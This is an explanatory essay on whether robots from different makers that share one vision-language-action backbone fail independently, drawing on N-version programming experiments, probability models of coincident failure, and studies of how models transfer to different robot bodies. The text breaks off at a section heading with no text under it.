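# Whether different hardware and environments keep robot failures independent when robots share a model

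## What do robots built on one model share, and what would independent failure mean?

Robots from different makers increasingly run on the same few AI models. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Most VLAs contain a backbone, a large vision-language model that its developer has already trained on images and text from the web, and several makers may start from the same one. An error in a shared model might cause harm across many robots, or differences in body, sensors, control software and workplace might keep each failure local and unrelated to the rest. Which of these happens determines whether a large fleet (all the robots that run the same software, whoever owns them) has a steady, low number of separate accidents or occasionally has a great many from one cause.

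Suppose one maker sells an arm that packs orders in warehouses, and another sells a humanoid that does chores in homes. Both use the same backbone, which mistakes a clear bottle of solvent for a bottle of water. The arm packs the solvent in a box of drinks, and the humanoid pours it into a glass. The two machines have different joints, cameras and workplaces, and each moves as it should for a bottle of water. Mistaking the solvent for water is a semantic error, a mistake about what is in the scene, what it means or what should be done. Letting the bottle slip from the gripper would be an execution error, a mistake in carrying out a correct plan.

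The two robots are invented, but sharing a model in this way is ordinary. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that develops robot models, describes two businesses that use its π0.6 model. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in American warehouses, in one case for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Each business runs its own fine-tuned version of the model, which was trained further for that work. Boston Dynamics (2026) has also announced that it aims to put Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into its Atlas humanoids.

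### From camera to motor

Each robot's command starts with an image from its own camera. The arm's camera may point down at the bottle from the wrist while the humanoid's points across at it from head height, so one image might show the label and the other only the back. Sharing begins at the next step, the vision encoder, which is the network that turns each image into a few hundred numerical tokens. The encoder usually comes with the backbone, according to *Physical AI*, a monograph on the field by Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026).

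The backbone then combines the image tokens with the words of the instruction and produces a set of features, a numerical summary used to generate the robot's movements. The backbone is the part that different makers most often have in common. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which presents an open robot and model, lists the usual families as Qwen-VL, PaliGemma, Prismatic and SmolVLM, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The list is short, but it doesn't count how many robots use each family. Some backbones are far larger, such as the general-purpose DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters used in *ScaleVLA* (2026).

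The action head, which turns the backbone's output into movement commands, is only partly shared. *ScaleVLA* takes the design of its action head from NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 but initializes the weights randomly and trains them on robot demonstrations, so it shares only the design. A maker that adopts a complete VLA, as Weave and Ultra did, also gets a trained action head and then adjusts it.

Many current action heads work by flow matching. The head starts with random numbers and shifts them, in a few steps, towards a plausible sequence of movements, so two identical robots facing an identical bottle may reach for it in slightly different ways. This randomness doesn't help with the solvent problem, because it changes the path of the hand but not how the robot interprets the bottle. The backbone computes its features once per observation, and the head reuses them at every step.

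In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, whose action heads have access to the scene and the instruction only through the backbone's features. They conclude that the connection between words and objects is "entirely inherited" from the backbone. They also altered the instructions for 10,000 sampled moments from LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks, and measured how the predicted movements changed. Reversing a direction had a large effect, but naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little. Action heads evidently use some of what the backbone supplies and disregard some of it, so a misreading in the backbone can reach every robot's action head without changing every robot's movement.

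The controller sits below the action head. It is fast local software, specific to the robot, that turns movement commands into motor signals within set limits. Jayaraj (2026), in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, notes that many VLAs issue whole actions or short batches of them, while a common industrial motor loop corrects itself about 1,000 times a second. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the model's outputs have the intended physical meaning only if they match the robot's control interface. The controller may slow a movement, reshape it or refuse it. But it works with positions, speeds and forces, which can be the same for pouring solvent as for pouring water.

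The motors and the contact with the object come last, and both depend on the embodiment, which is the robot's body, including its joints, gripper, sensors and the way it accepts commands. Replacing a two-fingered gripper with a many-fingered hand creates a new embodiment even if the arm stays the same.

*Physical AI* puts the whole division into a pair of formulas, here slightly condensed:

z = f(Eₑ(h), ℓ, ηₑ)

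A ~ π(z, ℓ, ηₑ), with π's settings specific to robot e

In these, h is what the robot has observed and done so far, ℓ is the instruction, and ηₑ is a description of robot e's body. Eₑ prepares that robot's sensor data, f is the shared model, z is its summary of the situation, and π produces the movements A. If f gives the same z for solvent as for water, no choice of π can recover the difference from z. Robot e can avoid the shared mistake at this stage only if its sensors deliver something that distinguishes the two liquids or its maker has changed f. Makers often do change f, since fine-tuning can alter the backbone as well as the head, and two makers' copies then differ by an amount that has to be measured by experiment.

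The boundary between shared and separate parts is also moving. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a single model that controls a humanoid's whole body, which extends the shared part towards the motors. In November, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) described NVIDIA's promotion of world action models. These models replace the older backbone-and-head arrangement and predict what will happen next in the scene along with the robot's actions. A maker that adopts one still shares a pretrained model with other makers, but the shared errors may then include wrong predictions as well as wrong labels.

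### What independence means

Two robots fail independently when learning that one has failed doesn't change the estimated chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. If each robot mishandles one bottle in a thousand, independent robots would both mishandle the same bottle one time in a million.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a measure. The paper studies automated decisions such as the screening of job applications, where one applicant may face similar software at every company. The measure is the rate at which all the systems fail the same person, divided by the product of the systems' separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 matches independence. For the bottles, suppose each robot still fails on one in a thousand, but half of those are bottles that both robots get wrong.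 They now fail together on one bottle in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate expected under independence. Because the measure adjusts for each robot's own failure rate, two excellent robots can have a very high ratio if the few cases they get wrong are the same.

A related measure is the failure correlation, ρ, which describes how much more often two robots fail in the same period than they would if their failures were independent. It is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the robots always fail together.

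Whether robots fail independently depends on what causes their failures, not on how different their hardware is. Two identical arms running the same software fail independently if the only thing that ever goes wrong is wear in each arm's own gripper. The warehouse arm and the humanoid share almost no hardware, yet both make the mistake of picking up the solvent.

### Simultaneous failures, repeated failures and shared conditions

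People who disagree about shared models are often talking about different events. In a simultaneous failure, many robots fail at about the same time. In a repeated failure, the same defect causes many robots to fail at different times and places, as when the arm packs the solvent in March and the humanoid pours it in June. A shared condition is an event, such as a storm, power cut or software update, that reaches many robots at once.

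A shared condition can stop robots that have no software in common. When the power fails in a district, every machine on mains electricity stops, whoever made it and whatever model it runs. A burst of simultaneous failures is therefore poor evidence of an error in a shared model. The absence of a burst is equally poor evidence that the model has no error, because robots with the same defect may encounter the situation that exposes it at different times.

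Failures can look independent when counted by day even if both robots fail on the same demand, which is the engineering term for one situation that a system must handle correctly. Suppose each of the two robots encounters a clear bottle of solvent on one day in a thousand, at unrelated times, and always misreads it. Each robot then fails on one day in a thousand, and both fail on the same day one day in a million, as independence requires. Measured by day, ρ is therefore zero. But if an engineer puts the same bottle in front of both robots, both fail every time. Comparing daily logs and giving both robots the same test would lead to opposite conclusions about the robots, even with correct arithmetic.

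An operator who has not yet heard of the defect can also learn something about June from the March accident. The accident does not make the humanoid more likely to encounter a bottle of solvent, but it shows what will happen when it does. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this kind of warning from one robot applies to another.

Robots that share a defect fail simultaneously when something exposes them all to the triggering situation at the same time. A drinks company might launch a new bottle that the robots mishandle across a country in one week, or the supplier of the shared backbone might release a faulty update overnight. The update is worse because it introduces the defect as well as determining when the robots encounter it.

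### The spread of harm and its average

Correlation changes how failures cluster but not how many there are on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each fail on one day in a thousand averages one failure a day, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days pass with none, and a day with ten or more comes about once in ten million days. If the robots always fail together, 999 days in a thousand pass with no failures, and on the remaining day all 1,000 robots fail.

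This is why a shared model can look attractive even though many robots may occasionally fail together. If it is more accurate than what each maker would have built alone, every robot fails less often. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines a similar tradeoff. Algorithmic monoculture is its term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a single crop that a single disease can destroy. The paper shows that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even without a shock. The usual view, as the paper describes it, is that monoculture improves the average in normal times and makes shocks worse.

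Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the candidate ranked second. On average, it would have hired someone better by using an independent ranking of equal accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions and for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

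The result depends on the firms competing for the same candidates. Two robots in different buildings do not usually compete for anything, so the average number of failures stays the same even if their failures bunch together. The average harm per failure could still rise, because robots may compete for help. Both Weave and Ultra keep remote staff who step in when the model goes wrong. A team large enough for scattered failures cannot attend to several hundred in the same minute. Robots would wait longer, and a failure that someone would normally have caught in seconds could go uncorrected.

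### The case for local failures

The sceptical case comes mostly from remarks that robot engineers make while discussing something else. One of the clearest is from Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at Four Growers, an agricultural robotics company, and was writing about whether a downloadable robot model could spread as Meta's Llama language model did. Jayaraj argued that the model is not enough by itself, since every installation also needs its own controller, safety limits and tuning. One small four-legged robot turned neatly to the right, but dragged its feet and lost contact on the mirror-image turn to the left, because the loads on its legs were uneven even though the code was symmetrical. If one robot cannot get the same result from a command and its mirror image, there is little reason to expect the same result from two robots of different makes.

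Workplaces also change over time. Cameras get knocked, fixtures move and dirt builds up. Jayaraj observes that when a production robot starts to fail, its model may still be producing exactly the same outputs as when it passed its acceptance test. Robot companies struggle to pool fault records the way driving companies pool miles, partly because contracts keep the data separate and partly because "a fault on one line often does not generalize to the next."

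That last remark is about the value of data, but it also suggests something about harm. If the record of a fault in one factory teaches little about the next factory, then the fault itself is unlikely to recur there. This is a substantial claim about repeated failure, but Jayaraj says only "often" and gives no counts. The faults in the article are also nearly all physical, such as slipped tools, worn seals and mistimed contact. Mistaking a solvent bottle for water is a different sort of fault. Jayaraj also grants that the data stay fragmented "even when the model does not." Other sceptics add that fleets are still too small for many robots to meet the same problem at once.

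### The case for inherited failures

The opposing case starts from what Bommasani and colleagues call the component-sharing hypothesis: if decision-makers build their systems from the same components, such as training data or a pretrained model, the systems will tend to fail the same people. Under this hypothesis, two companies' errors can coincide even if their software isn't identical. The group's tests firmly supported the hypothesis for shared training data. Support was mixed for shared pretrained models, where much depended on how each user had adapted the model.

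*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, applies the same idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models failing on the same inputs. In its example, a bank's fraud system has five specialised agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Criminals find wording that the base model misclassifies, all five agents pass the transaction, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The agents have different jobs, as the arm and the humanoid do, but this does not stop them from making the same mistake.

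A later explainer, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, stresses that such failures are hard to notice because a shared mistake looks the same as well-founded agreement. It also warns that changing supplier may not prevent them. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second robot would therefore be a poor check on the first if both were built on the same backbone, or even on two backbones with similar training.

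None of these three works is about robots. Reid and colleagues consider only software agents within one organisation, and their fraud case is hypothetical. The argument can be extended to robots because the action head receives information about the scene only through the backbone. That makes it plausible for semantic errors, but it gives no reason to expect two robots to make the same physical error, such as dropping the same bottle.

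For a shared semantic error to stay a local matter, at least one of the following would have to be true:

- Sensors: different cameras and viewpoints give the backbone different enough images that it misreads the scene for one robot and not for another.
- Site: workplaces differ so much that the situation which exposes the error in one of them seldom arises elsewhere.
- Body: the same wrong intention leads to different movements in different machines, and to harm in only a few.
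- Controller: the local software changes or refuses the movements that would have done the damage.
- Local safeguards: emergency stops, force limits and people nearby contain the harm after the robot has begun to act on its mistake.
- Fleet size: too few robots run the model for its errors to add up to much.

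## Do separately built machines in different places fail independently?

Sceptics expect unrelated failures for two reasons, which need separate treatment. Different companies build the robots, so the machines might fail on different demands. The robots also work in different places, so they might seldom face the same demand.

Engineers have studied the effect of building programs separately since the late 1970s, using a technique called N-version programming. Several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A machine then runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if most of the versions fail on the same input, which would be very rare if they failed independently. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals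 around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between the programs turned the lights red.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email, to avoid accidentally giving hints.

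Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

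Teams 3,000 miles apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that Knight and Leveson found in more than one program appeared in programs from both universities.

About half of the 45 faults found in the study involved two or more programs. The two unshared faults that the study describes are slips. In one, a student typed y[i] instead of y[j], and the program failed 1,297 times. The shared faults are mistakes of understanding. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between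 them is 180 degrees.

The 180-degree mistake is the experiment's closest parallel to two different robots making the same misreading. It made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. Yet every input that made the second program fail also made the first one fail. The differences in code changed how often the mistake caused failures, but did not make those failures independent.

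Programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures. Some special inputs were difficult in several parts of the problem at once.

### The critics and the later experiments

The experiment drew fierce criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and from several former students. They objected that students had written the programs as a class project, without a prescribed development method and with only 200 acceptance tests. They also thought the problem was too small to allow much variety. In their own flight-control study, which followed stricter rules, the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

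In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were an entry check, run after each student's own testing. The programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, although Knight and Leveson conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures coinciding with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

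They mainly argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not run a statistical test. By then, a NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had run one on 20 other programs and had also rejected independence.

The critics had a better case on the size of the effect. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) compared the main experiments. In the NASA experiment, using three programs that voted together instead of a single program reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only four. In a later flight-control experiment with tighter procedures and fewer common faults, the factor was about thirteen.

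Bishop also thought that the missile problem might be close to a worst case, because its specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true whenever any one of its inputs is true. A wrong value for one condition therefore affects the answer only when all the others are false. The inputs that make them false are the same for every program, so unrelated errors cause failures together. Bishop's analysis indicates that this mechanism alone could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common. The tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson measured therefore can't be used to estimate the figure for robots. But common failures also limited the benefit of voting in experiments with little scope for this effect.

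Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The experiment used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

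Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Dependence had reduced the benefit of building the programs separately but had not removed it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much mixing models improves voting. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems and simulated votes among the solutions. Votes among five solutions from more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from a single model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

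This suggests that choosing a different backbone would give robot makers some protection, but nothing close to independence. The percentages can't be applied directly to businesses such as Weave and Ultra, which fine-tune the same model for different work, because code differs from camera images and fine-tuning alters a model more than a new prompt does.

### Why separate teams fail on the same demands

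Eckhardt and Lee (1985) published a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before the missile results appeared in full. They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the versions that teams might have written. θ(x) is the chance that a version drawn this way fails on demand x. It is close to 0 for a demand that nearly all versions handle correctly, and 0.5 for one on which half of them fail.

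Take two versions whose teams had no contact of any kind. On one particular demand x, each fails with probability θ(x) and neither affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find the chance of a joint failure on the next demand, whatever it turns out to be, average this over all demands, weighting each by how often it occurs. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

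P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over demands, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between demands. If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be E[θ]². Variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence, and equally common only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose that 90% of demands are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. The average version fails on 1.09% of demands. If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a demand would be 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.0010, which is about eight times as high.

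The excess arises because one version's failure is evidence that the demand was a hard one. The failure raises the probability of a hard demand from 10% to 92%, and so raises the other version's chance of failing from about 1% to 9%. The excess can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of demands cause no failures in any version and joint failures are about 110 times as common as independence predicts.

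Two robot makers that share no backbone model, training data or staff should therefore still expect their robots to fail in some of the same situations. For example, a clear bottle with its label turned away is hard for any camera to see.

If both makers use the same unmodified model and their robots give it equivalent inputs, any demand that makes one copy fail also makes the other fail, so the probability that both fail is E[θ], or 0.0109 in the example. Separate building makes joint failures about eleven times rarer, though they are still eight times as common as they would be under independence.

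### When different methods do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same demands are difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and allowed each method of development to have its own difficulties. If method A fails on demand x with probability θA(x) and method B with probability θB(x), both fail on it with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over demands gives

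P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two machines fail together less often than independent machines would.

Suppose A and B each still find 10% of demands hard, but no demand is hard for both. On the 20% that are hard for one of them, the chance of a joint failure is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand. On the rest it is one in a million. The overall chance is about 0.00002, roughly a sixth of what it would be if A and B failed independently.

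The formal argument for diverse hardware is that different robots can find different situations hard. Glare might blind the camera on a warehouse arm's wrist but not the one on a humanoid's head, while distance might cause problems only for the humanoid. Each robot would then handle most of the situations in which the other fails. This benefit shrinks as the situations they find hard overlap more, as they would if glare blinded both cameras.

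| Two robots that each fail on 1.09% of demands | Chance that both fail on the same demand | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Same unmodified model, equivalent inputs | 0.0109 | 92 times |
| Separate builds, all hard demands in common | 0.0010 | 8 times |
| Separate builds, half of hard demands in common | 0.0005 | 4 times |
| Separate builds, a tenth of hard demands in common | 0.00012 | equal |
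| Separate builds, no hard demands in common | 0.00002 | about a sixth |

In this example, the two robots fail independently only when nine-tenths of the demands that are hard for one are easy for the other.

Bishop describes a case of negative covariance in a reactor-protection software project, where certain pairs of faults coincided far less often than chance would suggest. One program's fault always produced the answer 1, and the other's always produced 0. The correct answer had to be one or the other, so these faults could never make both programs wrong at once. Other pairs of faults in the project coincided far more often than chance would suggest, mostly because of problems in the specification that both teams had used.

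In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give the closest analysis to the case of different robot bodies. They consider two safety systems for a reactor, one that uses temperature readings to decide when to shut it down and one that uses pressure readings. The systems differ in their sensors, actuators and software. Littlewood and colleagues regard this as a good way to improve reliability, but expect the failures to remain positively correlated. Different hardware doesn't establish independence, so an assessor who wants to claim it has to measure it.

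In their longer review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues argue that different sensors and actuators reduce the correlation between physical failures but give no assurance about design faults in the processing. By that reasoning, diverse robot hardware should reduce correlation most for execution errors and sensor faults. It should help less with a semantic error that originates in a shared backbone, unless the hardware also changes the backbone's inputs.

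### Two robots, two demands

In the cases so far, both machines face the same demand at the same moment, as the voting programs do. Robots in different buildings usually face different demands, and this can matter more than their hardware.

Two robots that run the same fixed model fail independently if their demands are unrelated, whatever defects the model has. Let p₁ be the share of the first robot's demands that end in failure, and p₂ the share for the second. One robot's demands give no information about the other's, so both fail with probability p₁ × p₂, as independence requires. This holds even if the robots are identical in every part. The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula came from giving both versions the same demand, and it disappears when each robot has its own.

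Sceptics are therefore right about simultaneous failures in this case, but the reason is that the robots face the situations that cause failure at different times, rather than that the machines differ. For the same reason, two robots that always misread solvent can have a daily failure correlation of zero if they encounter it on days that are independent of each other.

Computer engineers have used this effect. Littlewood and colleagues cite Tandem computers, which ran two identical copies of their software on loosely linked machines. The copies were seldom in exactly the same state, and the pair survived 82% of the failures that software caused.

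But small differences do not always help. Paul Ammann and John Knight reran programs from the missile experiment on slightly altered inputs that had originally made them fail. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%. Likewise, a robot that misreads the solvent bottle could read it correctly once the camera moves a little, or could misread it from almost every angle.

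### Conditions that affect both robots

Two robots do not fail independently if something makes both their demands harder at the same time. Littlewood and colleagues divide a machine's operation into conditions, such as production and maintenance or day and night shifts. Two machines that fail independently within each condition still do not fail independently overall if their failure rates rise and fall together from one condition to another. R. P. Hughes had described physical components under stress in a similar way in 1987. The mathematics is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with conditions in place of demands.

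Suppose each robot has a 0.001 chance of failing in an ordinary week. In one week out of a hundred, a national promotion fills homes and warehouses with a confusing new bottle, and the chance rises to 0.05. Averaged over all weeks, each robot's chance of failing is p = 0.00149. Both fail in the same week with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000026. This is about 12 times the figure for independence. The failure correlation follows from

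ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

and comes to 0.016. This looks small because most failures still happen to one robot alone, but a robot is 12 times as likely as usual to fail in a week when the other has failed. A storm or power cut would enter the calculation in the same way.

### A defect that nobody has found

Robots whose demands are unrelated can still have dependent failures if nobody knows whether their shared model is sound. Littlewood and Miller point out a "precise duality between input choice and program choice" in the Eckhardt–Lee model. The same mathematics that shows how one uncertain demand can link the failures of several programs also shows how one uncertain program can link failures on several demands. Neither pair of authors was writing about robots, so what follows is a new application of their mathematics rather than a published result.

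Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model contains a certain defect. Without it, each robot has a 0.001 chance of failing in a year, and with it the chance is 0.02. The robots work in unrelated places, so their failures would be independent if everyone knew whether the defect was there. For someone who doesn't know:

- One robot fails with probability 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029.
- Two robots both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.02² = 0.000041.
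- Independence would give 0.0029² = 0.0000084.

Joint failures are about five times as common as they would be if the robots failed independently, and ρ is 0.011. One robot's failure raises the probability of the defect from 10% to 69%, which raises the other robot's chance of failing from 0.29% to 1.4%. The humanoid's owner can draw the same kind of inference from the warehouse's accident in March.

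For any one model, this dependence reflects only ignorance of whether the model has the defect, since its robots fail independently either way. But regulators, insurers and buyers have to make decisions before they know. The dependence would also show up in failure counts across many models. If one model in ten had such a defect, a thousand robots running a sound model would have about one failure a year between them, and a thousand running a defective one about 20. Those 20 could be spread across the country and the year, so they would be repeated failures rather than simultaneous ones.

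In the example, 100 robot-years without a failure lower the probability of the defect from 10% to about 1.6%. But this holds only if the robots with the clean record faced the same mix of demands as the robots being assessed. Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers can't use a program's test record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Although variety among workplaces makes a defect less likely to cause harm at two sites, it also makes a clean record at one site weaker evidence about the next, so it helps the sceptical case less than it first appears to.

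The same calculation works for robots that differ. If the defect is present with probability d, and raises the two robots' yearly chances of failure by Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + d(1 − d)Δ₁Δ₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the robots' overall chances of failing. A difference in hardware, site or safeguards can weaken the link created by the defect only by making Δ₁ or Δ₂ smaller. If an extra sensor on the humanoid catches the misreading every time, Δ₂ is zero and the failures are independent, however much software the robots share. If the sensor catches half of the misreadings, the excess of joint failures halves. A different arm that pours the solvent by a different movement leaves Δ₂ unchanged.

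Each robot's unrelated failures do not affect the added term, but they can make it hard to detect. Suppose each robot has a 5% chance of failing in a year for other reasons, such as dropping things or jamming. If the defect is present, it still adds 19 failures a year for every thousand robots. Yet over many models, joint failures would be only about 1% more common than under independence, and ρ would fall below 0.001. An analyst who looked only at totals would probably conclude that the robots fail independently. To find the defect, the analyst would have to sort the failures by cause.

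## How many failures come from a robot's own body, controller and site?

Studies that sort robot failures by cause differ widely on which kind is most common. In one set of 181 failures on a cheap robot arm, 94% involved an unstable grasp. In another experiment, a well-known VLA failed all 20 attempts, each time because it did not follow the instruction correctly. The sceptical case holds only if physical faults are both common and specific to each machine, and most of the available counts measure only how common they are.

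### Why the same command produces different motions

Suppose the warehouse arm and the humanoid both receive a command to move the hand forward three centimetres and close it on a bottle. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), explains why the results may differ even if both accept commands in the same coordinates.

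A model learns how images and movements went together on the robots in its training data, and a camera in a different position changes that relationship. The controller may carry out the same command at a different speed or scale. An arm of a different length may fall short of the bottle or hit something on the way. The shape and number of the hand's fingers determine where it touches the bottle and which grasps will hold, while friction and wear affect whether the bottle slips. These differences may hardly matter on an easy task, but on one that depends on contact they can cause slipping, a half-inserted part, or too much force.

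The embodiment gap is the survey's term for the distance between a shared model and a working robot. Three of the researchers independently coded 21 groups of methods to show where the gap lies. For each group, they recorded what it mainly shares between robots and what work mainly remains before a new robot can use it. The table gives the number of groups in each combination.

| What the methods mainly share | Connecting plans to the robot's skills | Matching the control interface | Contact and force | Safety and recovery |
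|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and plans | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perception of objects and places | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Desired changes to objects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Actions and skills | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Descriptions of the robot's body | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

For 19 of the 21 groups, the main remaining work concerns the control interface or physical contact. This supports the sceptics' view that a shared model always needs something local before it can move a particular machine. But the table counts methods, not failures, and the survey does not use it to estimate how much work each method needs. The coders agreed well on what the methods share (κ = 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on what remains (κ = 0.33). They mostly disagreed about whether the control interface or contact was the main remaining work, so the total of 19 is more reliable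 than its division into 12 and 7.

The last column is empty because the researchers used that category only if safety or recovery was a method's central unsolved problem. They take its emptiness as a sign that the field has neglected the subject, so it doesn't show that robots already stop safely and recover well. They also looked for records of safety stops, human interventions and recoveries in nine groups of published systems, and found no counts for seven of them. A published success rate may therefore leave out failures that a person caught in time, and few studies record enough to show what went wrong.

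### Moving a model to an unfamiliar arm

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock et al., 2026) measured how much a change of body matters by running VLAs on three arms absent from their training data: a Franka with an unfamiliar gripper and wrist camera, a six-jointed YAM and a seven-jointed Kinova. Each arm attempted two everyday tasks, such as putting an object in a container or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 trials per task.

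Every openly released VLA in the comparison scored zero on the unfamiliar arms. One was a version of π0.5 that its developers had tuned for the DROID research robot, where it did well. Most of the other released models failed on the DROID robot too, although some had been trained on data from it. Their zeros on the new arms therefore partly reflect a general need for tuning. The π0.5 result is the clearest case of a capable policy (a program that turns observations into movements) failing because the robot's body changed.

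Zha and colleagues blamed the way VLAs represent actions. The backbone usually learns to output numbers or arbitrary symbols for movements, which have little connection to the language it learned earlier. Putting all robots in one coordinate system had not solved the problem. Language-action pre-training (LAP) turns each short stretch of recorded motion into a phrase with a fixed form, such as "move forward 3 cm". A program writes the phrases, so the data doesn't need to be labeled by hand. Half of the phrases describe the movement relative to the robot's base and half relative to its hand.

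The backbone learns to predict these phrases from the images and the instruction. An action head learns the exact movements at the same time, but its training cannot change the backbone. When the robot is working, the system skips the phrases and the head produces movements directly from the backbone's features, 25 times a second.

The resulting model, LAP-3B, averaged 52% on the unfamiliar arms without further training. This was about twice the score of the best comparison model with the same architecture and data, which suggests that the phrases themselves caused the improvement. The experiment tested only single arms and included no tasks that need very fast or very precise control.

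*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model small enough to run on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The company's announcement gives no success rates for the adapted robots and still describes moving skills between bodies as "incredibly difficult".

Differences between robot bodies today can make a good policy fail completely. This kind of failure does little to keep harm local, because an arm that can't pick anything up fails on the first day of testing, and its maker fixes it or doesn't sell it. The failures that matter for the public are those that remain after each maker has tuned its robots, and a test without tuning can't measure them.

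Research is also reducing the differences in how models represent different robot arms. In LAP-3B, the features for unfamiliar arms largely overlapped with those for familiar ones, while in the comparison model they stayed separate. This overlap helps skills transfer to a new arm, but mistakes in the shared features might transfer too.

### 320 trials on a cheap arm

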